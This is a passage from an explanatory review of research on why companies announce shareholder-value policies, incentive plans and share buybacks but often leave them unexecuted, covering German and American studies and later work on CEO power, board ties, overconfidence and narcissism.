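Companies that promised to tie pay to shareholders' interests (the agency explanation) were 6 percentage points more likely than the others to leave their plans unused. With about a hundred plans in each group, that difference could easily arise by chance, so the agency explanation is not a reliable sign of whether a company will use its plan. Share prices still rose more when a company gave this explanation, whether or not the company made grants.

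*Pay for Talk*, a later study of letters to shareholders from 334 US firms, also gives little reason to read such language as a sign of restraint. It found that chief executives who used more shareholder-value language were paid more, and that the relationship was stronger where shareholder activism was stronger. This does not show that the language raised their pay, since executives of more successful companies might both earn more and talk more about shareholder value.

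## Judging a policy that states no number: shareholder value at German firms

Researchers can check buybacks and LTIPs by counting shares and grants, but many company policies state only a general aim. A manufacturer may announce that it will run the business for its shareholders, or an AI developer may pledge to put safety first, without saying what it will do differently. Anyone judging such a policy has to decide which practices would count as carrying it out, and the verdict may depend on that choice. Edward Zajac, who had co-written the American studies of LTIPs and buybacks, faced this problem when he and Peer Fiss studied German companies that declared a commitment to shareholder value in the 1990s.

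### Why shareholder value was contested in Germany

A company committed to shareholder value aims above all to make its shares worth more. This was the usual view of a company's purpose in the United States and Britain, but German law treated shareholders as only one of several groups that a company served. *Meaning structures in a contested issue field* (Meyer and Hoellerer, 2010) reports that many observers saw shareholder value as a challenge to the local consensus in Germany and Austria, and to people with a stake in it.

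Some of those people were the owners. In 1998, scattered small shareholders held an average of only 26 percent of the shares of the 100 largest German companies, according to Höpner's *Corporate Governance in Transition* (2001). Families held 18 percent, the state 14 percent, and other companies, including banks, another 14 percent. Banks earned interest on loans to companies they partly owned, so they preferred a safe borrower to one that took risks for higher profits. They also voted the shares that millions of small customers had deposited with them. Founding families often wanted to keep control and pass the company on, and governments could use their holdings for political ends.

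Employees had formal power too. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, employee representatives filled half the seats on the supervisory board, which oversees management. Managers also needed the consent of an elected works council to change overtime or introduce new payment methods. Many senior managers were engineers who cared more about products than about the share price.

During the 1990s, the three largest commercial banks (Deutsche Bank, Dresdner Bank and Commerzbank) hoped to compete with the big American banks and began to treat their shareholdings as investments that should earn a good return. Other banks did not follow. Fiss's *The Emerging Discourse of Shareholder Value Management* describes how the business press added pressure. In 1991, *Manager Magazin* calculated that about 60 percent of 180 large listed companies earned less than their cost of equity capital.

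### Coding the declarations and the practices

In *The Diffusion of Ideas over Contested Terrain*, Fiss and Zajac (2004) followed 112 of the largest listed German companies from 1990 to 2000 to see which ones espoused shareholder value, meaning that they publicly declared it as their policy. Two native German speakers read the annual reports and counted a statement only if it contained the English phrase "shareholder value" or its German equivalent, *Unternehmenswertsteigerung* (increasing the company's value). This narrow rule left little to the coders' judgment, and they agreed closely. No company had espoused the policy in 1990, but more than 60 percent had by 2000.

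As evidence of practice, Fiss and Zajac looked for three changes:

- a "value-based" control system, which judges managers by measures such as whether a division earns more than its capital costs;
- a stock option plan for managers;
- accounts that follow international or American standards, because German rules made it easy to hide large cash reserves.

Many companies that espoused shareholder value had made only some of these changes, or none. The study's summary statistics cover 249 company-years (one espousing company in one year). Companies had a value-based system in 32 percent of these company-years, a stock option plan in 27 percent, and international accounts in 26 percent. Even if the three changes never overlapped, companies had made none of them in at least 15 percent of company-years. The reported correlations imply that the share was roughly half, because companies that made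 one change were more likely to make the others.

That half includes delays as well as lasting decoupling. A company that espoused the policy in 1996 and introduced stock options in 1998 contributes years without action, even though it eventually acted. The law also held companies back at first, until a series of reforms between 1990 and 1998 made stock options and international accounts easier to adopt.

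In another respect, the test is more lenient than the one in the American LTIP studies, because adopting an option plan counts as practice. A company that adopted a plan but never granted an option would pass.

### Which owners and managers made a difference

Fiss and Zajac classified owners by what they seemed to want as well as by type. They divided banks and industrial companies by whether they had espoused shareholder value in their own annual reports. They divided governments by the party that led them, and families by generation, on the theory that later heirs care more about returns and less about keeping the company. They measured owners' power in bands of voting rights starting at 5, 25, 50 and 75 percent. An owner with 25 percent, for example, can veto some important decisions, and one with 50 percent has majority control.

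For managers, they used the chief executive's age and education. They expected people trained in law or economics to accept shareholder value more readily, because the idea comes from those fields. After allowing for company size, performance and other factors, the main results were as follows.

| Owner or manager | Effect on espousing the policy | Effect on adopting the practices |
|---|---|---|
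| Banks that had espoused it | More likely | More likely, and more practices |
| Banks that had not | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Industrial companies that had espoused it | More likely | More practices, but only in the fullest model |
| Governments led by the pro-business party | More likely | No clear effect |
| Families in the first or second generation | No clear effect | Less likely to adopt any, but only in the fullest model |
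| Chief executive with a law or economics degree | More likely, especially if younger | More likely, especially if younger |

The results for governments show why declaring a policy and carrying it out need separate tests. Pro-business governments seem to have encouraged companies to declare the policy without making sure they followed it. Fiss and Zajac had expected this, because such governments still had to consider employees and other groups. Banks and industrial companies often had seats on the supervisory board and knew enough about management to check whether the policy was carried out.

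Fiss and Zajac concluded that more powerful and more committed key actors made decoupling less likely, whereas American companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to leave their LTIPs unused. The two findings are compatible because an American chief executive stood to lose from an LTIP, while a German bank that wanted higher returns stood to gain from shareholder value. In both countries, the more powerful people tended to get what they wanted, so power causes decoupling only when the people who hold it don't want the policy carried out.

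Suppose two companies each have one owner holding 30 percent of the votes. One owner is a bank that has embraced shareholder value and pushes for the new practices. The other is the founder's family, which resists them because it wants to keep the company as it is. A researcher who measures only the size of the largest holding would treat the companies as identical. Across many companies, the two effects could cancel out and make it seem that ownership does not matter. Fiss and Zajac note that earlier research on concentrated ownership had produced inconclusive results. The American measures of chief executive power have the same problem, because they predict decoupling only if chief executives dislike the program.

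The evidence that banks affected practice is better than the evidence that they affected espousal. The study's averages imply that banks that had espoused shareholder value held 5 percent or more of the votes in only about six of the 684 company-years used to study espousal. Other companies with such owners had often already espoused the policy and so had left the sample. These banks appear in about 40 of the 249 company-years in the data on practices, where each step up the voting bands went with about 59 percent more practices.

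Researchers should also be careful when inferring what owners want. A bank may not mean what it writes in its annual report, although the link between these banks' holdings and actual practices suggests that they did, at least about other companies. Party labels are a weaker guide to owners' views. Höpner argued in a later paper that employees and small shareholders often form an implicit alliance against management in disputes over managers' power, so a party close to the unions may support some of the same reforms as investors.

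Fiss and Zajac disagree with Höpner about whether markets led companies toward shareholder value. Fiss and Zajac found little sign that companies espoused the policy because they depended on the stock market or sold abroad. Höpner scored the 40 largest listed industrial and commercial companies on their shareholder orientation in the late 1990s. Companies scored higher if they faced foreign competition or if institutional investors owned more of their shares, and these two factors accounted for more than 60 percent of the differences in scores.

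The studies probably disagree partly because they set up their comparisons differently. Höpner compared industries that faced little foreign competition, such as retailing and construction, with industries that faced a lot, such as chemicals. Fiss and Zajac controlled for industry, which removes most of that difference. They also studied when companies first declared the policy, while Höpner measured how far companies had gone in practice. Markets may therefore explain much of the difference between industries, and owners and managers more of the difference within them.

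### How companies described the change

Companies declared their commitment to shareholder value in different ways, and Fiss found that in most early annual reports they simply accepted what investors were asking for. In 1995, the carmaker Daimler-Benz told shareholders that its management's primary aim was to offer them attractive returns. Unions, politicians and much of the press then attacked the idea. The metalworkers' union called Daimler's chief executive a "Rambo", and the chairman of the Social Democratic Party denounced shareholder value as an intellectual disorientation.

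Many companies changed their wording. Daimler wrote in its 1996 report that it could increase its value only if it also considered employees, customers and suppliers. Others denied any conflict, as Altana did in its 1999 report by presenting shareholder value and corporate responsibility as complementary. Some companies replaced the English phrase "shareholder value" with the German one, which could be understood to include everyone with a stake in the business.

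Fiss and Zajac (2006), in *The Symbolic Management of Strategic Change*, tested these patterns in a sample of German corporations. They found that companies chose wording that suited their own stakeholders' preferences, and that some used language that separated what they espoused from what they implemented. The stock market responded positively when the wording suited the institutional setting. In Germany, such wording probably left room for employees as well as shareholders.

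Investors may have expected a company that reassured its employees to meet less resistance and therefore be more likely to carry out the change, so a positive response does not mean that the wording fooled them. Fiss also reports that the share price of Thyssen, a heavy-industry group, rose in 1996 after *Manager Magazin* claimed that the company was considering a strategy more focused on shareholder value. This single episode is weak evidence that investors could react before a company had done anything.

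The changes in wording also complicate the 2004 study because they changed what companies had promised. A company that promises to balance the interests of shareholders and employees has not clearly broken its word if it never introduces stock options. The coding rule required only a statement using one of the two terms, so it could treat this company the same as one that put shareholders first. The analysis also treated espousal as permanent, so if a company dropped the policy after the backlash, its later inaction could still count as decoupling.

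### How the verdict depends on the indicators

The judgment of Thyssen depends heavily on which practices are measured. Thyssen wrote in its 1997 annual report that raising shareholder value would "remain our overriding goal". Höpner used a different list from Fiss and Zajac, with four indicators: the quality of the annual report, the quality of investor relations, the use of profitability goals, and the incentives in executive pay. Thyssen's annual reports were better than average, and it had a profitability goal. Its investor relations were very slightly below average, and its executive pay scored 30 out of 100, compared with an average of about 54.

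The table applies four possible rules to Thyssen and two other companies that made similar declarations in their 1995 reports. A company passes on reports, investor relations or pay if it scores above the average, and on profitability goals if it has such a goal.

| What counts as carrying out the policy | Thyssen | AGIV | Metallgesellschaft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four | Yes | Yes | Yes |
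| Profitability goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong incentives in executive pay | No | Yes | Yes |
| All four | No | No | Yes |

Under the loosest rule, all three companies carried out their policy, but under the strictest, Thyssen and AGIV did not. A weakness of the strictest rule is that it compares companies with one another, so some must fall below the average even if all have changed a great deal. Höpner also recorded Thyssen's profitability goal in about 1999, after the company had merged with its rival Krupp, so Thyssen may not have had that goal when it made its declaration.

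Some practices are also better evidence of commitment than others. Höpner reports a survey of works councils at 24 of the 40 companies, which rated their agreement with various changes from 1 (no) to 3 (yes). The average was 2.81 for the switch to international accounts but only 1.61 for company-wide profitability goals. Employees' representatives apparently welcomed more open accounts, so a company could adopt them without putting shareholders first. Executives may likewise want stock options for the extra pay. Profitability goals are better evidence, since a company that adopts them is more likely to have faced opposition.

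But a researcher who insists on profitability goals may be holding the company to a promise it never made. *Laying a smoke screen*, a study of listed companies in Austria, found that companies facing conflicting demands often used concepts with no fixed meaning and were deliberately ambiguous. A company that has done this can object to almost any list of practices used to judge it. The researcher can limit the problem by taking the list from the company's own words where possible, fixing it before looking at the results, and checking whether the findings hold under a different scoring rule. Fiss and Zajac tested both whether companies had adopted any of the three practices on their list and how many they had adopted. The result for banks that had espoused shareholder value appeared in both tests, but the results for industrial companies and founding families each appeared in only one.

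## What predicted unexecuted repurchase plans: chief executive power, board ties and past practice

American companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to leave incentive plans unused, while German banks that wanted shareholder value helped to bring it about. Buybacks allow a finer test of what explains the gap between announcing a plan and carrying it out, because researchers can measure how much of each plan a company completed. In their 2001 study of American buybacks, Westphal and Zajac found that companies that bought few shares tended to have powerful chief executives, to share directors with other companies that had left plans unused, and to have left incentive plans unused themselves. However, most of these effects are small in the main statistical model, and later studies have produced conflicting results on chief executive power.

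### Why power and experience might matter

A buyback gives shareholders cash that the chief executive could have spent on expansion, and independent directors represent those shareholders. Westphal and Zajac therefore predicted that companies would carry out less of their buyback plans when the chief executive had more power over the board.

A chief executive who wants to keep the cash must also realize that the company can announce a buyback, buy little and suffer no harm. This was less obvious in the 1980s than it may seem now. Many finance studies examined how share prices responded to buyback announcements, but according to Westphal and Zajac, none from that period considered that companies might not follow through. An executive could learn this tactic from a director who had watched another company use it, or from her own company's past. Westphal and Zajac expected both kinds of experience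 to reduce purchases.

They also expected experience to matter more under a powerful chief executive. Suppose a director tells two chief executives about a company that announced a buyback and bought nothing, but whose share price still rose. The one who dominates her board can do the same, but the story is of little use to the other, who answers to directors who want the purchases made.

Experience with one kind of program might also affect how directors view another. Companies presented both LTIPs and buybacks as ways to make managers serve shareholders. A director who has seen a company adopt a pay plan but make no grants under it may come to think that a buyback can also be announced without being carried out.

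### How the study measured power, ties and past practice

Westphal and Zajac combined four facts about each company into an index of CEO power over the board:

- how long the chief executive had held the job, compared with the directors' average time on the board;
- what share of the directors had joined the board after she became chief executive;
- whether she also chaired the board;
- how much of the company's stock the directors owned.

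A chief executive usually has a say in choosing new directors, and those she helped choose may feel obliged to support her. If she also chairs the board, she can more easily suppress dissent. Stock gives directors votes and a personal interest in the share price, so larger holdings by directors lower her power score. Westphal and Zajac combined the four measures using principal components analysis, which weights them so that a single score captures as much of their variation as possible. The scores average zero, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.06.

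The index records conditions that make a chief executive likely to be powerful, and nobody observed one overruling the board. It also measures levels of power, not changes in it, so it may not show what would happen if a company reformed its board. Westphal found in 1998 that when companies made their boards more formally independent, for example by appointing a separate chair, some chief executives responded with political behavior that left the board weaker overall.

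Two companies have a direct board interlock when one person sits on both boards. A carmaker and an airline that share no director still have a looser, two-step tie if a director of each sits on the same bank's board. Westphal and Zajac counted two-step ties only through financial institutions, whose boards bring together executives from many industries.

Each company's score for board ties was the average fraction of announced shares left unbought by tied companies that had adopted a buyback plan in the previous five years. If a company shared directors with three others that had bought 80, 30 and 10 percent of their announced shares, the unbought fractions would be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and its score would be 0.6, close to the sample average of 0.59. A similar score for LTIPs used the shares that tied companies had reserved but not granted. A company's own record was scored the same way, using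 buyback plans adopted in the ten years before the current one and any earlier LTIP.

The outcome was the percentage of its planned repurchases that a company made in each of the next five years, which averaged 9 percent. Westphal and Zajac compared each year's purchases with the company's situation in the year before, so if the chief executive changed partway through a plan, the power score changed too.

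### Allowing for which companies adopted plans

As with incentive plans, companies that adopt buybacks are not a random sample, so comparing only those companies could mix the effect of the chief executive's power with that of shareholder pressure.

Westphal and Zajac used a two-stage Heckman selection model to deal with this. They first used 2,652 company-years, with and without a new plan, to estimate how likely each company was to adopt one in a given year. They then estimated purchases among the adopters, including the result of the first stage as an extra variable. If the companies most likely to adopt also tended to buy more or less than others, this variable should account for the difference.

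The correction is most convincing if the first stage includes factors that affect adoption but not later purchases. Westphal and Zajac included two candidates, the time between the company's earlier adoptions and the number of plans it had adopted in the past ten years. Both probably help predict adoption, but they may also affect purchases, since a company with several open plans can buy under one and neglect another.

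The second stage also controlled for industry, company size, share performance, the chief executive's stockholding and several financial measures, including cash flow and debt. The chief executive's stockholding made no clear difference, although one might expect an executive who owns many shares to favor buying them back.

### What predicted fewer purchases

As Westphal and Zajac had predicted, companies bought back fewer shares when chief executives had more power over their boards. They also bought back fewer when companies with which they had direct or two-step ties had left more of their own planned buybacks unexecuted. Direct ties to companies with unused LTIPs had a similar effect, but two-step ties to such companies had no clear effect. The three clear tie effects were stronger under powerful chief executives.

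The company's own record predicted purchases less consistently. Companies that had left LTIPs unused bought back less stock in every version of the model. Past buybacks had a clear effect of their own in only one of the four versions, although they predicted fewer purchases when the chief executive was powerful.

Westphal and Zajac suggest that companies may be wary of neglecting the same kind of program twice, because observers would notice. This explanation relies heavily on a small difference between two estimates. The estimate for past buybacks was −0.008 in most versions and the estimate for past LTIPs was about −0.010, each with a standard error (how far an estimate could be off by chance) of 0.005. The two estimates are therefore statistically indistinguishable, even though only one consistently passed the test for significance.

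For every predicted effect, Westphal and Zajac used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction and are easier to pass than the more usual two-tailed tests. At the 5 percent level, an estimate must be about 1.64 times its standard error to pass a one-tailed test and 1.96 times to pass a two-tailed test. The estimate for CEO power was −0.004 with a standard error of 0.002. A ratio of two would pass both tests, but both numbers are rounded so heavily that the unrounded ratio could be below 1.96. The estimates for direct ties to companies with unexecuted buybacks are roughly three times their standard errors, so the statistical evidence is stronger for board ties than for CEO power, the result for which the study is best known.

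The main results held when Westphal and Zajac followed plans for two or three years instead of five, when they left out tender offers, and when they removed the chair's position from the power index and entered it separately. The results also held when they adjusted for outstanding stock options, which matters because some companies buy back shares mainly to offset those they give to staff.

### How large the effects are

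Westphal and Zajac report coefficients but don't explain what they mean for a typical plan. Multiplying a coefficient by the standard deviation of its predictor gives the change in yearly purchases when that predictor rises by one standard deviation. For CEO power, 1.06 times −0.004 is about −0.4 percentage points. Under a plan for 10 million shares, the average company bought 900,000 in a year, and one whose chief executive's power was one standard deviation above average would have bought about 858,000.

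The next table applies the same calculation to the other predictors, using the version of the model that includes them all. The middle column is for a chief executive of average power. The right-hand column is for one whose power is one standard deviation above average, and it excludes the 0.4-point reduction from the higher power itself.

| Predictor, raised by one standard deviation | Change under an average chief executive | Change under a powerful chief executive |
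|---|---|---|
| Unbought buybacks at directly tied companies | −0.7 points | −1.1 points |
| Unbought buybacks at companies with two-step ties | −0.6 points | −1.1 points |
| Unused LTIPs at directly tied companies | −0.8 points | −1.3 points |
| Unused LTIPs at companies with two-step ties (not significant) | −0.2 points | −0.3 points |
| The company's own unbought buybacks (not significant under an average chief executive) | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
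| The company's own unused LTIPs | −0.4 points | −0.9 points |

A company with a powerful chief executive and direct ties to companies that had bought little would therefore buy about 7.5 percent of its plan each year, compared with 9 percent for the average company. The difference of 1.5 percentage points (0.4 plus 1.1) is a sixth of the average company's yearly purchases. Over five years it would add up to almost 8 percent of the plan, if nothing else changed.

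When the chief executive's power is one standard deviation below average, the same rise in unexecuted buybacks at directly tied companies lowers yearly purchases by only about 0.3 points, less than a third of the effect under a powerful chief executive. The effect of the company's own past buybacks disappears under the weaker chief executive. We would expect this if executives learn that plans can go unused but only some of them can act on it.

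These differences are modest, and most of the variation between companies comes from other sources. Raising all seven predictors by one standard deviation would cut purchases from 9 percent a year to about 3. But the predictors are nearly unrelated to one another, so hardly any company would be that high on all of them.

The study's simple correlations imply much larger effects than the model does. Yearly purchases have a correlation of −0.22 with CEO power and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Taken alone, these figures imply that companies buy 3.3 points less when CEO power is one standard deviation higher, about eight times the model's estimate.

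Controlling for the other variables in the published correlation table would still leave an effect of well over 2 points, because they are only weakly related to CEO power. The gap is similar for the other six predictors, whose correlations imply effects four to nine times as large as the model's estimates. A change of units cannot explain these gaps, because it would have changed the standard errors in proportion, and they are about as large as expected for a sample of this size.

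The cause may lie in parts of the model missing from the correlation table, such as the industry adjustments or the corrections for adoption and for similar purchases from year to year. Westphal and Zajac do not reconcile the two sets of figures. Together, the seven predictors appear to explain roughly 30 percent of the variation in yearly purchases based on the correlations, but less than 2 percent based on the model's coefficients. In both sets, power, ties and past practice go with fewer purchases, so the direction of the results is much more secure than their size.

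### Other explanations for the same pattern

Directors and companies choose each other. A cautious director who likes companies to hold plenty of cash may join several boards that share this preference, and those companies might all buy back few shares without learning from one another. Companies may also look for directors with experience of businesses like their own. Westphal and Zajac controlled for industry and finances, which accounts for some of these similarities, but they could not measure what directors and companies wanted from each other.

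Their results for LTIPs make one version of this objection less plausible. Granting performance shares costs little cash at first, so if tied companies bought few shares because they all needed the cash, there would be no obvious reason for unused pay plans at some of them to predict uncompleted buybacks at others. But directors who sit on several lax boards and tolerate neglect of any program aimed at shareholders could produce the same pattern. A better test would check whether a company's purchases change after a board tie ends for an unrelated reason, such as a director reaching a mandatory retirement age.

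Board ties to companies that had themselves bought little predicted fewer purchases. The number of ties does not seem to be the problem, since companies with more board ties of every kind bought slightly more under their plans. Westphal and Zajac had thought that well-connected executives might feel less need to buy.

A company's own record is open to a similar objection. If a company is always short of spare money or always finds a better use for it, it will repeatedly leave plans unfinished, and its past will predict its future even if it has learned nothing from them. Westphal and Zajac checked whether a poor record merely identifies companies with powerful chief executives. They found almost no correlation between a company's past record and its current chief executive's power (0.02 for buybacks and 0.04 for LTIPs), which they attribute to changes of chief executives and directors between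 plans.

The broadest objection is that a company may stop buying back shares because it needs the cash for something researchers can't see, such as a new research project, a lawsuit or a price war. Westphal and Zajac reply that the list of such reasons is almost endless, but that they are "random events" with no link to chief executive power or board ties. Random events would make purchases harder to predict, but they would not make companies with powerful chief executives buy less on average across hundreds of companies and several years.

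This reply works for lawsuits and price wars, which can happen to any company, but is weaker for acquisitions and expansion, which chief executives choose. A long-serving chief executive may have more ambitious plans, and her board may agree that they are a better use of the money than a buyback. Westphal and Zajac's model includes the ratio of market value to book value, a common but rough measure of investment opportunities. This ratio can't distinguish a powerful chief executive who hoards cash from one whose directors trust her with it for good reason.

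### Later evidence on past practice and confidence

Later researchers have tested parts of this account, but none of the three studies discussed here repeats the 2001 design. Andriosopoulos, Andriosopoulos and Hoque (2013), in *Information disclosure, CEO overconfidence, and share buyback completion rates*, followed 400 buyback announcements by nonfinancial British companies from 1997 to 2006. British companies had to report their purchases by the next trading day, so the data are much more precise than American data from the 1980s. The companies bought nothing after 219 of the announcements, a far higher share than in any of the American studies.

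Past practice predicted completion more clearly in Britain than in the United States. Companies that had completed more of their previous buyback also completed more of the current one, even after Andriosopoulos and colleagues controlled for company size, debt and chief executive traits. Their averages appear to count companies with no earlier program as having completed zero percent. When this is corrected, companies that bought nothing in the current program had completed about 21 percent of their previous one, compared with about 73 percent for companies with above-average completion in the current program. As with the American result, a stable difference between companies could explain this as well as a learned habit.

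Andriosopoulos and colleagues also tested whether overconfident chief executives complete more of their buybacks. Executives whose pay and career already depend on one company would normally cash in valuable stock options early. The researchers therefore classed a chief executive as overconfident if she held an option into its final year even though it was at least 40 percent in the money, meaning the shares traded well above the price at which she could buy them. Such an executive presumably expects the shares to rise further and so sees a buyback as a bargain. Of the companies with above-average completion, 26 percent had an overconfident chief executive, compared with 6 percent of the companies that bought nothing.

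That contrast may be exaggerated. In the study's data, 24 percent of the chief executives were women, far too many for British companies of the period, which suggests that missing records were entered as zeros. If missing stock-option records were also entered as zeros, some overconfident executives were counted as not overconfident. Information was also missing most often where companies bought nothing. The chief executive's tenure was available for about two-thirds of those cases, compared with more than nine-tenths of cases with above-average completion.

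*CEO Optimism and the Credibility of Open-Market Stock Repurchase Announcements* (2017) reports that companies with optimistic chief executives are more likely to buy back shares after announcing that they will. This result and the previous one both fit the idea that follow-through depends on whether the chief executive wants the purchases. A chief executive who thinks the shares are cheap has a reason to buy them, whatever her power over the board.

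### Narcissistic chief executives

Narcissistic chief executives, unlike overconfident ones, appear to buy back less stock. *The beguiling behaviour of narcissistic CEOs* (Boamah and Banerjee, 2024) studied S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2018. It measured narcissism by the size of the chief executive's signature, taking the area of a rectangle drawn around it and dividing by the number of letters in the name. This measure is indirect, but it avoids questionnaires, which executives could answer to suit themselves. A second measure, how often they spoke in the first person singular, gave similar results.

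A one-standard-deviation rise in a chief executive's narcissism score was associated with a 14.9 percent higher likelihood of announcing a buyback and a 14.7 percent lower likelihood of buying any shares in a given year. Companies with more narcissistic chief executives also kept more of their cash flow as cash, while other companies showed no such tendency. Boamah and Banerjee suggest that these executives announce buybacks to show they disagree with the share price, and then keep the cash.

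The two halves of this result come from separate comparisons. For each year, Boamah and Banerjee measured whether a company announced a buyback and whether it bought any shares, but not how much of each announced program it completed. A company that announced nothing in 2010 could still count as a buyer that year because it was finishing a program from 2008. The pattern therefore suggests, but doesn't directly show, that narcissistic executives leave more of their programs unexecuted.

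The researchers tried to separate the effect of a chief executive's narcissism from the kind of company that hires narcissistic executives. They looked at 206 cases in which a chief executive left because of death, illness or retirement. Announcements increased when the successor was more narcissistic, but did not clearly decrease when the successor was less so. This test covered only announcements. The best evidence on actual purchases comes from comparing similar companies in the same industry and year. That comparison gave the same result as the main analysis, but it can't rule out unmeasured differences between the companies.

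### Mixed results for power

The later studies give less support to the claim that powerful chief executives hold back purchases. In the British data, companies completed a larger share of their buybacks when the chief executive had held that job for longer, and a smaller share when she had spent longer at the company in any role. Only the second finding fits the explanation given by Andriosopoulos and colleagues, that long-serving chief executives resist buybacks because they are entrenched. Time as chief executive is closer to what Westphal and Zajac measured, and it predicted more completion, although in the fullest model the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Neither measure compares the chief executive's tenure with that of the directors.

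The American evidence on chief executives who chair the board also conflicts with the 2001 result. In their analysis of purchases, Boamah and Banerjee found that companies were more likely to buy back shares when the chief executive held both posts. They infer that such executives can carry out a buyback without resistance from the board.

This finding and the one from 2001 could both be right if chief executives came to like buybacks more after the 1980s. Equity-linked awards made up almost half of chief executives' pay in the later sample, and an executive paid in shares has a reason to support the share price. But equity pay had no clear link to purchases in the same analysis, so this explanation is still a guess. Whether the chief executive also chairs the board is a crude measure of power in these data, since 71 percent did, and it was only one of four items in the 2001 index.

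In the same analysis, companies with a larger share of outside directors (those who do not work for the company) on their boards made more purchases. This agrees with Westphal and Zajac's argument that independent boards carry out buybacks, although their own index did not count outside directors.

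## Telling deliberate non-execution from changed circumstances and inability

Chief executive power and board ties help predict which companies will leave a buyback unfinished, but they don't establish why a particular company did so. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which differ in what executives intended when they announced the program and whether they could have carried it out.

According to Westphal and Zajac, executives deliberately do not carry out announced buybacks because they want to keep control of the cash. Simkovic describes a related idea from finance, the false signaling hypothesis, in which managers announce a buyback to push up the share price.

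In *The Option to Repurchase Stock*, Ikenberry and Vermaelen (1996) see nothing wrong with an unused repurchase program. Managers who work for long-term shareholders should buy only when the shares are cheap, so an unused program may just mean that the shares were never cheap enough.

A company may also lack the money, or its managers may disagree about what the program requires. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) found that some companies unintentionally fail to carry out their policies because of this kind of confusion.

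Finally, executives may sincerely intend to buy shares but take longer than the period the researcher studies, or drop the plan when the reason for it disappears. Under the option explanation, by contrast, they plan from the start to buy only if the shares are cheap.

### How an unused option can be worth having

Suppose a company has 100 million shares that its managers correctly value at $50 each, or $5 billion in total. The board authorizes the company to buy back 10 million shares. The market price is equally likely to move to $40 or $60, while the true value stays at $50.

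If the price falls to $40, the company spends $400 million on the buyback. That leaves $4.6 billion for the remaining 90 million shares, or $51.11 each. If the price rises to $60, the same purchase costs $600 million and leaves only $48.89 a share. If the company had to buy in both cases, its remaining shareholders would have $50 a share on average and gain nothing from the program. If it can choose, it buys only at $40, which raises the average to $50.56.

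Ikenberry and Vermaelen call this an exchange option, because the company can exchange the market price of a share for its true value. If V is the true value, P the market price and N the number of shares authorized, the option pays N × (V − P) when V is higher than P, and nothing otherwise. In the example, it pays $100 million half the time, or $50 million on average. The money comes from the shareholders who sell at $40, so only those who keep their shares benefit.

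If a hundred such companies announced this program, about fifty would never buy a share, and none of those fifty would have misled anyone. The permission is also valuable before a company uses it, so the share price could reasonably rise on the announcement. But since an open-market program costs so little to announce, nearly every company should want one. *Share Repurchases as a Tool to Mislead Investors* (Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues, 2006) notes that investors could then learn little from the announcements.

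The option explanation is hard to disprove because outsiders can see the market price but not the managers' estimate of true value. If bad news lowers the price to $40 and the managers' estimate to $38, careful managers buy nothing. Failing to buy at a low price is therefore suspicious only if managers believed the shares were worth more.

### Whether companies buy when their shares are cheap

Stephens and Weisbach found that companies bought more shares after the share price had fallen, as the option explanation predicts. In Westphal and Zajac's model, however, the previous year's share return had no clear effect on purchases.

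Prices often fall because a company's prospects have worsened, so a better test needs a fall unrelated to the company. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani found one in the 2003 trading scandal at American mutual funds. When savers withdraw their money, a fund may have to sell shares regardless of their value, which can push prices too low. Companies exposed to these withdrawals became more likely to announce a buyback and bought more shares.

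Over longer periods, however, companies seem to time their purchases badly. *The cost of financial flexibility* (Bonaimé, Hankins and Jordan, 2016) studied 5,498 American companies that repurchased stock between 1984 and 2010. It compared the return on each company's actual purchases with the return it would have earned by spending the same total in equal quarterly amounts. The actual purchases returned 7.66 percent a year, while equal quarterly purchases would have returned 9.64 percent. Companies also tended to buy when their shares were expensive relative to the book value of their assets.

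These findings are compatible if companies buy during short dips but do most of their buying in prosperous years, when they have more cash and share prices are generally higher. Bonaimé and colleagues cite several studies in which companies paid less than the average price for the month or quarter, and conclude that any private information managers use must cover at most the next year.

Managers who timed their purchases badly may still have been sincere, since they could have meant to buy cheaply and misjudged the price. But waiting for a better price is a less convincing excuse for an unfinished program, because companies with low completion rates would also have done better with equal quarterly purchases. Bad timing cost more where managers were more entrenched, so some of them may have used their freedom for purposes other than finding a good price.

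Choubdaran Varnosfaderani offers another reason why a company might buy back few shares. In his explanation, managers who think their shares are undervalued weigh the immediate cost of buying against the cost of staying undervalued, which grows with time. They can wait if they expect good news to correct the price within a year, but buying now makes more sense if they expect the correction to take three years. Low completion would then mean that managers expect investors to recognize the company's value soon.

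Companies with low completion beat analysts' forecasts in the first two years after the announcement, while those with high completion beat them in the third and fourth. This fits the foresight explanation, but the good results may themselves have caused the low completion. A company that reports unexpectedly good profits in the first year will probably see its share price rise, and may stop buying back shares because they are no longer cheap. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the company was already holding back before the good news arrived.

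### Faking it and muddling through

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen investigated intent through 359 interviews about corporate social responsibility at 17 multinational corporations, an average of about 21 per company, with people inside and outside the firms. *It's not Just Hypocrisy if Firms Don't Do What They Say*, Pasquini's summary of the study for Bocconi University, reports that companies under identical pressure from outsiders neglected their policies in different ways and for different reasons.

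Crilly and colleagues distinguish "faking it", where managers intend the gap between policy and practice, from "muddling through", where the gap emerges without a plan. Managers faked it when they knew much more than outsiders about what the company was doing, and their response depended on what they thought was in their interest. Muddling through occurred when outsiders wanted conflicting things, and it depended on how far managers agreed about what was happening around them. Both were possible when parts of a company responded locally without coordinating across the firm.

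Suppose a manufacturer promises better conditions at its suppliers' factories. Customers want low prices, campaigners want higher wages, and a government wants the factories to stay open. The purchasing department takes the promise to mean more inspections, while the regional managers take it to mean longer contracts. Both may act in good faith and still do little that an outsider would recognize as keeping the promise.

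Interviews, unlike a count of purchases, can reveal this kind of disagreement, but managers have a reason to describe a deliberate failure as confusion. Interviewing outsiders as well makes a false account harder to maintain. Seventeen companies are enough to show that both patterns exist, but too few to estimate how common each is.

Muddling through is less likely with a buyback than with a social policy. A few people can carry out a buyback by instructing a broker, without first having to settle what "buying shares" means. They may still disagree about whether the company can spare the money, for example if the treasurer wants to reduce debt and a division head wants a new factory.

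### Companies with more cash sometimes buy less

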